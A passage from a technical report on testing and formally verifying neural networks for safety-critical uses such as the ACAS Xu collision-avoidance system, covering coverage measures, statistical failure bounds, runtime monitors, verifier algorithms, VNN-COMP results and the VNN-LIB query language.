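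Researchers have tried to get rid of the threshold. A 2023 measure called NLC measures how widely the outputs in each layer spread and how they vary together. Kim and colleagues show that adding tests can lower the NLC score. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. Two tests with outputs of 10 and −10 give a variance of 100, but adding two more with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests score 62.5 if the small outputs come first and 100 if they come last. In experiments on real networks, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

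Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have thus turned to the question of what properties a coverage measure must have before anyone relies on it. Kim and colleagues require that adding tests never lower the score, that the order of the tests make no difference, and that the score have a known maximum. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that it is difficult for earlier measures to be both good at detecting errors and sensitive to the variety of the tests. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) compared six measures on ten networks to see how the scores vary with a network's depth and the measure's settings. No measure has become the standard for neural networks that MC/DC is for ordinary code.

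### Metamorphic testing and scenario search

Metamorphic testing is another way to test without knowing the right answers. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then compares the two outputs. For ACAS Xu, a tester could mirror an encounter by reversing the signs of the angle to the intruder and of the intruder's heading, and by swapping left and right in the previous advisory. If the advisory for the original encounter is weak left, the one for the mirrored encounter should be weak right. A mismatch means at least one advisory is wrong.

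Choosing the right relation takes somebody who knows the task. For example, if the designers wanted aircraft to favour one side when they meet head-on, some mismatches would be correct. A network can also be wrong in both encounters and still pass. Tests of driving networks usually change the image, such as its blur or brightness, in ways that should barely affect the steering. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes work by Tian and colleagues that transformed images to raise neuron coverage in driving networks.

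These methods test one decision at a time, whereas an aircraft collides because of a series of decisions. S-TaLiRo, a MATLAB toolbox from researchers at Arizona State University and the University of Colorado, searches whole simulated runs. The user supplies a simulator and a requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time. One such requirement is that the distance d between two aircraft stay at or above 500 feet for 60 seconds. The toolbox converts the requirement into a margin for each run:

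ρ = minimum over 0 ≤ t ≤ 60 of (d(t) − 500)

If the aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart, a run with a closest approach of 900 feet has a margin of 400 feet, and one with a closest approach of 620 feet has a margin of 120 feet. An optimisation program varies the starting positions and speeds to reduce the margin. If it finds a run with a closest approach of 480 feet, the margin is −20 feet and the run violates the requirement.

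The margin makes the search much more efficient than random simulation, because even a safe run helps show where to look next. The output is a run that an engineer can replay. If the search finds no failure, the user cannot tell whether none exists or the optimiser got stuck. The search also deliberately favours dangerous conditions, so the rate at which it finds failures does not estimate how often the system fails in service.

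### What failure-free tests show about the failure rate

An estimate of the failure rate needs tests drawn at random from the conditions of operation. Suppose that each test fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

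because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. If all 1.5 million simulated encounters in the early work on ACAS Xu had been independent and free of failures, they would have limited the failure rate to two per million encounters.

The limit is far stricter in aviation. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, give it as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for a safety-critical function such as flight control. If each test stands for an hour of operation, a developer needs three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years, to show that a network meets this limit. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take 342 years. A single failure raises the total to about 4.7 billion hours, and retraining the network to correct the fault restarts the count.

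Simulation makes testing faster but does not reduce the number of assumptions behind it. A simulator that ran 1,000 such tests a second would finish three billion in 35 days. Suppose a certain kind of encounter happens once in ten million flying hours, the network always fails in it, and the simulator never produces it. The true failure rate is then at least 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit, even though the tests recorded no failures.

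Levy and Perl want regulators to set an acceptable failure probability and a domain, and developers to show that they comply by using two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA makes small random changes to one input and records, for each change, the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. It fits a normal distribution to these values, after transforming them if necessary, and takes the area above a threshold as the probability of failure. gRoMA averages these results over many inputs of one category and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality. Neither tool needs access to the weights, so both work on networks that are too large for a formal verifier or whose weights are secret.

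On networks of the size used in ACAS Xu, RoMA came within 1% of an exact calculation in less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. This is impressive for estimating common failures, but an accuracy of 1% is too coarse to distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a billion. A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A practical sample has no points there, so a good fit in the middle does not show that the curve is accurate that far out. Guaranteeing a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ samples. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell curve does not always fit, for example when someone tests a language model with random typing errors.

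### Monitors in operation

Testing a network under expected conditions gives little evidence of how it will behave in unexpected ones, so developers also add an out-of-distribution monitor, which checks for unfamiliar inputs. The monitor gives each input a score that rises with its distance from the training data, often measured on the outputs of a hidden layer. To set the threshold, developers might score 10,000 familiar inputs that they kept out of training, sort the scores from lowest to highest and choose the 9,900th. In service, any input with a higher score triggers an alarm.

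The alarm threshold is set so that about 1% of familiar inputs trigger a false alarm. At one input a second, that is about 36 false alarms an hour, too many for a cockpit. Developers can raise the threshold, but then the monitor misses more of the unfamiliar inputs it is meant to catch. To get one false alarm in 1,000 hours, they would need a false alarm rate of one in 3.6 million, and at least several million familiar inputs to set the threshold reliably.

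The miss rate is harder to estimate because it depends on which unfamiliar inputs the developers collect. A monitor that catches 90% of foggy pictures may do much worse on snow, and developers cannot collect examples of conditions they have not thought of.

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of unfamiliar inputs with a false alarm rate of 1%, and one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar. Among a million inputs, it catches 90 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. Requiring several alarms in a row may help, but it delays the warning.

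Some tools check a network's behaviour directly, because a network can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies and found work on run-time verification, which checks a stated rule while the system runs, and on shielding, which blocks or replaces an unsafe action. ECSS (2024), the European space standards body, gives guidelines for using machine learning inside a "safety cage", where conventional software typically checks the network's inputs and outputs and switches to a simpler controller if they leave their limits. The simpler controller must then be safe enough to take over at any moment.

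### Why these results do not simply add to a proof

| Tool | Output | What the output is about |
|---|---|---|
| Data check | A score or a list of thinly covered groups | The dataset |
| Neuron coverage | A score between 0 and 1 | The neurons that the tests activated |
| DeepXplore, metamorphic testing, scenario search | A set of failures | Particular inputs or runs |
| Random testing without failures | A probability bound | Average behaviour in the sampled conditions |
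| Out-of-distribution monitor | An alarm | One input in service |
| Formal verifier | A proof or a counterexample | Every input in a region |

The probability bound looks easiest to combine with a proof. If R is the region that the proof covers, then

P(failure) = P(R) · P(failure in R) + (1 − P(R)) · P(failure outside R)

The proof makes the first product zero, provided that a failure means breaking the property that was proved. The developer still needs a bound from tests outside R, and also P(R), the chance that an input in service falls in R, which a verifier does not supply. If n of those tests pass and one encounter in 10,000 falls in the region of Property 3, the proof improves the overall bound only from 3/n to 0.9999 × 3/n. The proof may be worth more than this small improvement suggests, because it may cover the encounters in which a failure would be fatal. The equation gives all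 failures equal weight, so someone has to make that case separately, in a structured safety argument.

The coverage scores cannot be used in the equation, because nobody knows how to convert a neuron coverage of 0.8 into a probability. A test failure contradicts the proof only if it lies inside R, the region that the verifier has covered. Such a failure points to an error in the verifier or to a difference between the verified network and the program that the tester ran, so running some tests inside R can still be useful.

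A monitor could in principle detect when a proof applies. This is simple for ACAS Xu, since a few comparisons show whether the five inputs lie in the region of Property 3. For camera images, most of the available proofs only establish local robustness around stored images. A new image from a moving vehicle would almost never be close enough to a stored one for such a proof to apply, so the monitor would raise an alarm nearly all the time.

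## How formal verifiers work and what they can prove

A formal verifier covers infinitely many inputs in a finite number of steps by calculating with ranges of values, or with geometric shapes, instead of single points. A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show how the main methods work and why a verifier may fail to prove a true property.

### A worked example

Suppose that the inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and that the network computes

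y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5. The inputs to the ReLUs are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.

Interval arithmetic is the method that requires the least computation. It calculates lower and upper bounds on each node's value, layer by layer. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 2, and y ≤ 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because interval arithmetic treats z₁ and z₂ as independent. They can't both equal 2, since z₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and z₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1.

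Linear bounds keep the connection. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so

ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1

For a general range from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the line is u(z − l)/(u − l). Adding the bounds for the two ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, which improves the bound from 4 to 3. That is still above 2.5, so a verifier that stopped here would return "unknown".

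The remaining error comes from replacing each bent graph with a straight line. Splitting on the signs of z₁ and z₂ removes it, because a ReLU is exactly linear on either side of zero:

| Case | y | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ < 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| z₁ < 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| z₁ < 0, z₂ < 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every case y ≤ 2, which proves the property. 2 is the smallest possible upper bound, since the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives y = 2. That input would be a counterexample to a stricter property such as y ≤ 1.5.

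### Bound propagation with branch-and-bound

With 300 ReLUs, a table of all the cases could have 2³⁰⁰ rows. Branch-and-bound avoids most of them by splitting only where the linear bound fails. In the example, it starts from the linear bound of 3 and splits on z₁. If z₁ is negative, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the straight line for the second gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, so the verifier doesn't need to split this branch on z₂. If z₁ is not negative, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits on z₂, and both halves give 2. The proof needs three final cases instead of four, and in a large network the reduction can be enormous.

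α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, is the most successful verifier of this kind. The α in its name refers to lower bounds. If a ReLU's output enters the next layer with a negative weight, the verifier needs a line below the ReLU instead of above it, and any line αz with a slope between 0 and 1 will do. The program adjusts all these slopes together to tighten the final bound. The β refers to multipliers that bring conditions such as z₁ < 0 into the bound. The example does not need them, because each of its three final bounds holds over the whole square of inputs.

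α,β-CROWN can also add cutting planes, which are inequalities that cover several ReLUs at once. In the example, y ≤ x₁ + 1 is true for every allowed input, as one can check in each row of the table. It gives y ≤ 2 with no splitting at all. The difficulty is to find such inequalities without first working through all the cases.

Most of this work is matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can calculate bounds for many branches at once. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the organisers' report on the contest, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observed that the best tools were converging on this combination.

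A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. If it cuts the range of x₂ into four strips of width 0.5, interval arithmetic alone gives y ≤ 2.5 in each strip, which is just enough. This works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. But a small colour image has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

### Constraint solving

Constraint solvers instead search for an input that makes y greater than 2.5. They treat each node's value as an unknown and write the network as equations, together with the conditions a₁ = ReLU(z₁) and a₂ = ReLU(z₂).

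Reluplex, the 2017 verifier that proved Property 3, established this approach. It first solves the linear equations while ignoring the ReLU conditions, then tries to repair the conditions that its solution breaks. If repeated repairs fail, it splits a ReLU into its two cases. A first solution for the example might be x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a₁ = a₂ = 1.5, which gives y = 3. This is not a real counterexample, because z₁ = 1 requires a₁ = 1. Once the solver splits the ReLUs, the case where both ReLU inputs are positive requires 2x₁ > 2.5, which contradicts x₁ ≤ 1. The other cases also lead to contradictions, so no counterexample exists.

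Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. By default, it adds up how far a solution breaks each ReLU condition (0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in the example) and tries to reduce the total to zero. If it succeeds, it has found a counterexample. Marabou also runs bound propagation at every step of its search, so the two families now overlap. It came second in the 2023 competition, with the best score of any tool that ran without a graphics processor, but it is not in the 2025 or 2026 rankings.

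NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, borrows a technique called conflict-driven clause learning from programs that solve logic puzzles. When a series of choices leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT identifies which choices caused it and records a rule against repeating that combination. For instance, if it finds that two particular ReLUs can never both be positive, the rule eliminates a quarter of all possible combinations. NeuralSAT's developers say that users do not have to tune it for each kind of network.

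### Reachable sets

A third family of tools computes the set of all outputs the network can produce and checks whether any of them breaks the property. In the example, the square of inputs becomes a diamond in the plane of z₁ and z₂, with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The ReLUs replace every negative coordinate with zero, which leaves a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The output y is the sum of the two coordinates, so its possible values are exactly those from 0 to 2.

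NNV, from Vanderbilt University, and nnenum, from Stony Brook University, represent such shapes as star sets. A star set has a centre and a list of directions, with linear inequalities that limit how far the shape extends along them. It can represent each quarter of the diamond exactly, but an exact calculation has to split the shape at each ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive, so the number of pieces can grow as fast as the number of cases in the table.

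CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, rely mainly on zonotopes. These resemble star sets, but the shape extends by a fixed amount along each direction, whatever happens along the others. This makes them quicker to process. A zonotope must be symmetrical about its centre, however, so it cannot represent the triangle and has to enclose it in something larger. A standard way to do this in the example is to write each ReLU as

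a = z/2 + 1/2 + e/2

where e is a new unknown between −1 and 1. The sum is then y = x₁ + 1 + (e₁ + e₂)/2, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit is the same as that of the linear bound, and the lower limit is plainly too low because y is never negative. CORA and PyRAT tighten the result by splitting, as the other tools do.

NNV also has a statistical mode for networks too large for its exact and approximate methods. This mode gives only a probabilistic guarantee, so an engineer has to know which mode produced a result before using it as a proof. NNV and CORA can also analyse networks that control a moving system, which involves more than a single pass through the network.

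### What the tools accept and guarantee

All of these verifiers take a trained network, normally as an ONNX file, and a property, normally in the VNN-LIB language. They report that the property holds, give a counterexample, or stop without an answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reproduce the developers' descriptions of the current tools, and most of this table comes from them:

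| Tool | Networks it can handle | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks; ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and trigonometric functions | Complete for ReLU networks |
| Marabou | Networks built from more than ten kinds of non-linear function, including ReLU, maximum and sigmoid | Complete where every function consists of straight pieces |
| NeuralSAT | Every type in the regular competition, including convolutional networks and small transformers | Complete for ReLU networks |
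| nnenum | ReLU networks, including convolutional ones | Complete for ReLU networks |
| NNV | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and graph networks | Exact, approximate or only probabilistic, depending on the mode |
| CORA | Fully connected and convolutional networks; ReLU and sigmoid | The computed set contains every possible output |
| PyRAT | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks; ReLU, sigmoid and softmax | Complete for ReLU networks; allows for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor |

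Completeness is harder to achieve for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, because they stay curved however finely a verifier splits them, whereas a ReLU splits into two straight lines at zero.

Several of the tools depend on commercial software, and PyRAT is closed source. NNV and CORA need MATLAB, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use the optimiser Gurobi for some tasks. A manufacturer that wanted to rely on a verifier for certification would also have to consider the software it depends on.

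### The competition of 2025

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each task, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits total at most six hours. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost.

A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, no answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, so one error cancels 15 correct answers. Even with this penalty, a tool that guessed would gain points on average if it were right more than 93.75% of the time, and no certification authority would accept a proof with a 6% chance of being wrong.

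The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks, each chosen by at least half of the participants, and nine extended ones with less support. The best tool on each benchmark scored 100 and the others scored proportionally less, so the maximum for the regular track was 1,600. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. α,β-CROWN lost points on only two benchmarks. When the organisers rescored the results with a small tolerance for rounding errors, α,β-CROWN lost no points and NeuralSAT fell to 1,360.1.

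These scores overstate the performance of the winner, α,β-CROWN, for two reasons. Its team proposed four of the 16 benchmarks, though all participants could propose some. More importantly, a score of 100 means only that no other tool did better. For example, α,β-CROWN scored 100 on a benchmark of small image-recognition transformers although it solved only 125 of the 200 instances.

The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances, which check Properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and Properties 5 to 10 on one network each. When Katz and colleagues introduced these properties in 2017, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 instances, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. nnenum needed less than two seconds for many of them. Faster computers explain part of the improvement, but probably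 not most of it.

The aerospace company Collins contributed networks that estimate from sensor readings how long a mechanical part will last. The properties to verify include robustness, monotonicity (the estimate must move in the expected direction when a reading changes), and that the estimate stays within a stated range for given inputs. Six of the seven tools in the ranking solved all 62 instances, so engineers can choose between several tools for networks with up to about 260,000 weights and properties in which only part of the input varies.

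A high success rate may also apply only to very narrow properties. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a network has to recognise an object after the camera has moved slightly. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 instances, but the camera movements are as small as 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees, which is less than a robot vibrates when standing still with its motors on.

### The results of July 2026

The organisers presented the next set of results in Lisbon on 24 July 2026. There were 24 regular and six extended benchmarks, and the ranking included 13 tools. The two maximum scores differ, so the table also gives each score as a percentage:

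| Tool | 2025 (maximum 1,600) | 2026 (maximum 2,400) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 (98%) | 2344.0 (98%) |
| Vibecheck | – | 2278.6 (95%) |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 (77%) | 1813.6 (76%) |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 (89%) | 1725.5 (72%) |
| NNV | 796.4 (50%) | 1149.5 (48%) |
| CORA | 987.2 (62%) | 1055.5 (44%) |
| nnenum | 740.3 (46%) | 489.3 (20%) |

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94%. It also came first in the extended track, with Vibecheck second and PyRAT third.

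Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, one of the entries, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and a new search method that runs on graphics processors. Bak also helps to organise the competition, but every tool went through the same automatic evaluation. Both were also on the team that entered an updated version of nnenum, their group's older verifier, which came eleventh. If two people can build a verifier of this standard in two months, a shortage of good verifiers is probably not why the toolchain is incomplete.

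Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built another newcomer, SuperSimple, as a deliberately basic tool for comparison. It first searches for a counterexample by repeatedly adjusting the input to bring the output closer to breaking the property. If that fails, it calculates linear bounds and tightens them by adjusting their slopes, as α,β-CROWN does, but it never splits the problem into cases. According to Ladner and colleagues, it found 1,007 counterexamples, or 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. Simple methods are therefore good at finding faults, but most proofs seem to need more elaborate ones.

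These results come from experts who knew the benchmarks in advance and could tune their tools to them. A manufacturer with a new network might do worse. The organisers want to reduce such tuning in future.

### Why the number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty

The largest network in the competition, VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters (weights and biases), about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. It sorts photographs into categories. Yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGGNet16 instance in 2025, while many instances with much smaller networks defeated it:

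| Benchmark | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| Small image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 of 80 |

The main reason is that only some ReLUs need splitting. If the verifier can show that the number entering a ReLU stays positive, or stays negative, for every allowed input, that ReLU acts as a linear function. Suppose x₁ in the worked example lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. Then z₁ and z₂ both lie between 0.5 and 0.9, so y = 2x₁ ≤ 1.6 and neither ReLU needs splitting.

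An input image for VGGNet16 consists of 150,528 numbers. Some properties in the benchmark allow only one pixel to change, so nearly all of these numbers stay fixed. In the first layer of a convolutional network, each node depends on a small patch of the image, so most nodes keep the same value. In later layers, the change reaches more nodes but alters most of them only slightly. Few ReLUs then have inputs close enough to zero to switch, and the verifier can treat the rest as linear. Other properties allow every number to change, presumably by very small amounts.

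A verifier can therefore handle a very large network when the region is small. Covering fog, glare or a different viewing angle would require a much larger region, in which many more ReLUs could switch.

The type of layer matters too. Transformers multiply node values by one another and use smooth functions such as softmax. A verifier has to approximate each of these steps separately, and the errors build up from layer to layer. Another reason for the low success rate on transformers, 62.5%, is that the α,β-CROWN team had removed the instances that a basic method could solve. The drone controller's network has only 275 parameters, but no other tool scored on it in 2025.

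The difficulty of a proof also depends on how narrowly the property holds. In the worked example, the true maximum of y is 2. Proving a limit of 3 would need only the linear bound, while proving a limit of 2.5 requires splitting, even though the network and inputs are the same.

Relusplitter, a program from George Mason University, makes the point directly. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. To see how this is possible, take a ReLU whose input z always lies between 1 and 3. It never switches, so its output is just z. One can replace it with

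ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2

which also equals z, but now contains two ReLUs that switch at z = 2. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the instances in the benchmark built with this program, and PyRAT 35%. Two networks that behave identically can thus differ greatly in how hard they are to verify, so developers could make certification easier by choosing a suitable form of network early on.

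Training can have a similar effect. Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with a method that aims to make them robust and easy to verify, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Images and permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Correct and proved robust | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
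| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

A change of 2/255 means that each colour value may move by up to two of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. At that level, the wider network caused more than twice as many timeouts as the narrower one. At 8/255, width made no difference, and there were fewer timeouts even though the regions were larger, probably because training for the larger change produced simpler behaviour, though it also led to many wrong answers.

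The 2,994 instances without an answer took about 35 days of computing time. Low accuracy is a bigger obstacle to certification. Even in the best case, the network was both correct and provably robust on only two images in three, and better verifiers would not correct its wrong decisions.

### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Verification is in NP because running the network on a counterexample easily confirms it. It is also as hard as any other problem in NP, because 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, can be rewritten as a question about a network.

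In 3-SAT, one has to find true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The node ReLU(C − A − B) equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. A network can contain one such node for each clause and calculate

y₁ = 1 − (the sum of the clause nodes)

so that y₁ ≥ 1 only when every clause is true. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs a second output to exclude them. For each input x, the expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 but positive in between. If y₂ is the sum of these expressions, an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exists exactly when the original puzzle has a solution. A verifier that searches for such an input is therefore solving 3-SAT.

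Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used this idea to create a benchmark of 100 networks with known answers, half of which have a counterexample. The puzzles have up to 100 variables. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 benchmark problems, while PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but completed only nine of the 50 proofs.

NP-completeness means that if a method could verify every network in time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, every problem in NP could be solved comparably fast. Nobody has found such a method, but NP-completeness does not prove that the time must grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. It also describes the hardest cases, so it does not predict how long a particular network will take. The number of cases that the verifiers described here must check can double with each additional ReLU that might switch, so engineers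 cannot count on getting an answer by a given date.

### Different verifiers solve different problems

*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) tested whether one should simply use the verifier that wins a competition. The study ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image networks, with 100 images per network. The permitted change was 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each attempt could last up to an hour. The experiments took about 16 years of processor time and one year of graphics processor time.

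Five of the verifiers ran on ordinary processors. Besides Marabou and nnenum, these were VeriNet and Neurify, which both propagate bounds, and an early branch-and-bound program, BaB. For ReLU networks there were 2,500 instances with handwritten digits (MNIST) and 2,500 with small colour photographs (CIFAR-10):

| Verifier | Digits solved | Digits solved by no other | Photographs solved | Photographs solved by no other |
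|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 841 | 31 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 76 | 8 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 915 | 119 |
| BaB | 358 | 23 | 307 | 0 |

On the digits, every tool solved some instances that the other four could not. BaB solved the fewest overall but had more of these unique successes than VeriNet. On the photographs, there was no instance that all five could solve.

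König found similar differences among the three verifiers that used graphics processors. α,β-CROWN solved the most digit instances, 2,247. On the photographs, it solved 1,828, while BaDNB, a later version of BaB, solved 2,332, including 250 that neither of the other two could solve. Verifiers on faster hardware did not always solve more instances. On digit networks with sigmoid functions, VeriNet solved 581 of 600 instances on an ordinary processor, while α,β-CROWN solved 306.

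This supports running several tools side by side, but the benefit was modest. VeriNet and nnenum, with half an hour each, together solved 1,817 digit instances, while VeriNet alone solved 1,799 in an hour. On the photographs, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, and Neurify alone solved 915. The benefit may be smaller today, because the versions tested date from around 2022 and α,β-CROWN has since improved. However, König used the default settings, as a manufacturer might, whereas competitors tune their tools.

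Some of the differences come from the input formats a tool accepts rather than its method of proof. Most of the digit instances that Neurify failed to solve came from networks whose training images were stored as three-dimensional arrays, and Neurify accepts only arrays with two or four dimensions.

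## Stating requirements in a form that tools share

The verifiers in VNN-COMP take their properties in a common language, VNN-LIB. A requirement that an engineer writes as a sentence must be translated several times to become a VNN-LIB query, and a verifier cannot detect a mistake in any of these translations.

### From a sentence to a query

Katz and colleagues turned the sentence behind ACAS Xu's Property 3 (no clear of conflict for an intruder dead ahead and approaching) into limits in feet, radians and feet per second. The networks take none of these units. Before each run, the surrounding software subtracts a fixed number from every input and divides the result by another. For the distance these numbers are 19,791.091 and 60,261, so 1,500 feet becomes

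(1500 − 19791.091) / 60261 ≈ −0.30353

| Input | Limits in engineering units | Limits in the query |
|---|---|---|
| X_0, distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | −0.30353 to −0.29855 |
| X_1, angle to the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | −0.00955 to 0.00955 |
| X_2, intruder's heading | 3.10 to 3.14 radians | 0.49338 to 0.5 |
| X_3, aircraft's speed | 980 to 1,200 feet per second | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| X_4, intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 feet per second | 0.3 to 0.5 |

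The property sets no upper limit on either speed. The 1,200 is the highest speed for which the designers built the networks.

The output condition needs more thought. Y_0 is the score for clear of conflict, and the lowest score wins, so the network behaves properly if at least one other score is lower:

Y₁ < Y₀ or Y₂ < Y₀ or Y₃ < Y₀ or Y₄ < Y₀

VNN-LIB has no way to write "for every input". A query is a list of conditions, and the verifier looks for values that meet all of them at once. As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, the user therefore has to negate the requirement by hand. The opposite of "at least one other score is lower" is "no other score is lower", which gives this shortened query:

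```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
; ... the same for X_1 to X_4 and Y_0 to Y_4

(assert (>= X_0 -0.30353))  ; at least 1,500 feet
(assert (<= X_0 -0.29855))  ; at most 1,800 feet
; ... two lines each for X_1 to X_4

(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))  ; no worse than weak left
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))  ; no worse than weak right
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))  ; no worse than strong left
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))  ; no worse than strong right
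```

The query describes a dangerous encounter. If the verifier finds an input that matches the query, it reports "satisfiable" and returns that input as a counterexample. If it proves that no input satisfies P and breaks Q, it reports "unsatisfiable", which means the property is proved. Because the query uses ≤, a tie between clear of conflict and another advisory counts as a violation, which is the cautious choice.

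Two mistakes are easy to make here. If a user forgets to negate the output condition, the verifier returns an encounter in which the network behaved well, labelled as a counterexample. This looks odd enough that somebody will probably notice. Swapping the two limits on X_0 is a worse mistake, and an easy one to make with negative numbers. No distance is then both above the upper limit and below the lower one, so the verifier correctly reports "unsatisfiable" whatever the network does. A simple precaution is to run the query once without the output lines, since the verifier should then find an input at once.

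With images, the queries become too long to read. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness property, for a network with 792 inputs and ten classes, that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. A property of VGGNet16, which has 150,528 inputs, needs more than 300,000 limits. People write scripts to produce such files, and an authority would then have to trust the scripts as well. Higher-level languages such as CAISAR and Vehicle generate the queries from a shorter statement. Vehicle's documentation page *Verifying a specification* warns that one property often has to be split into many queries "in a non-obvious manner".

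### What VNN-LIB 1.0 left undefined

*Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNNLIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version of VNN-LIB, which is based on SMT-LIB, the common language of general-purpose logic solvers. It also describes CoCoNet, a program for viewing networks and converting them between formats. VNN-LIB was simple enough that each team could write a small program to read it, and the competition has used it since 2021.

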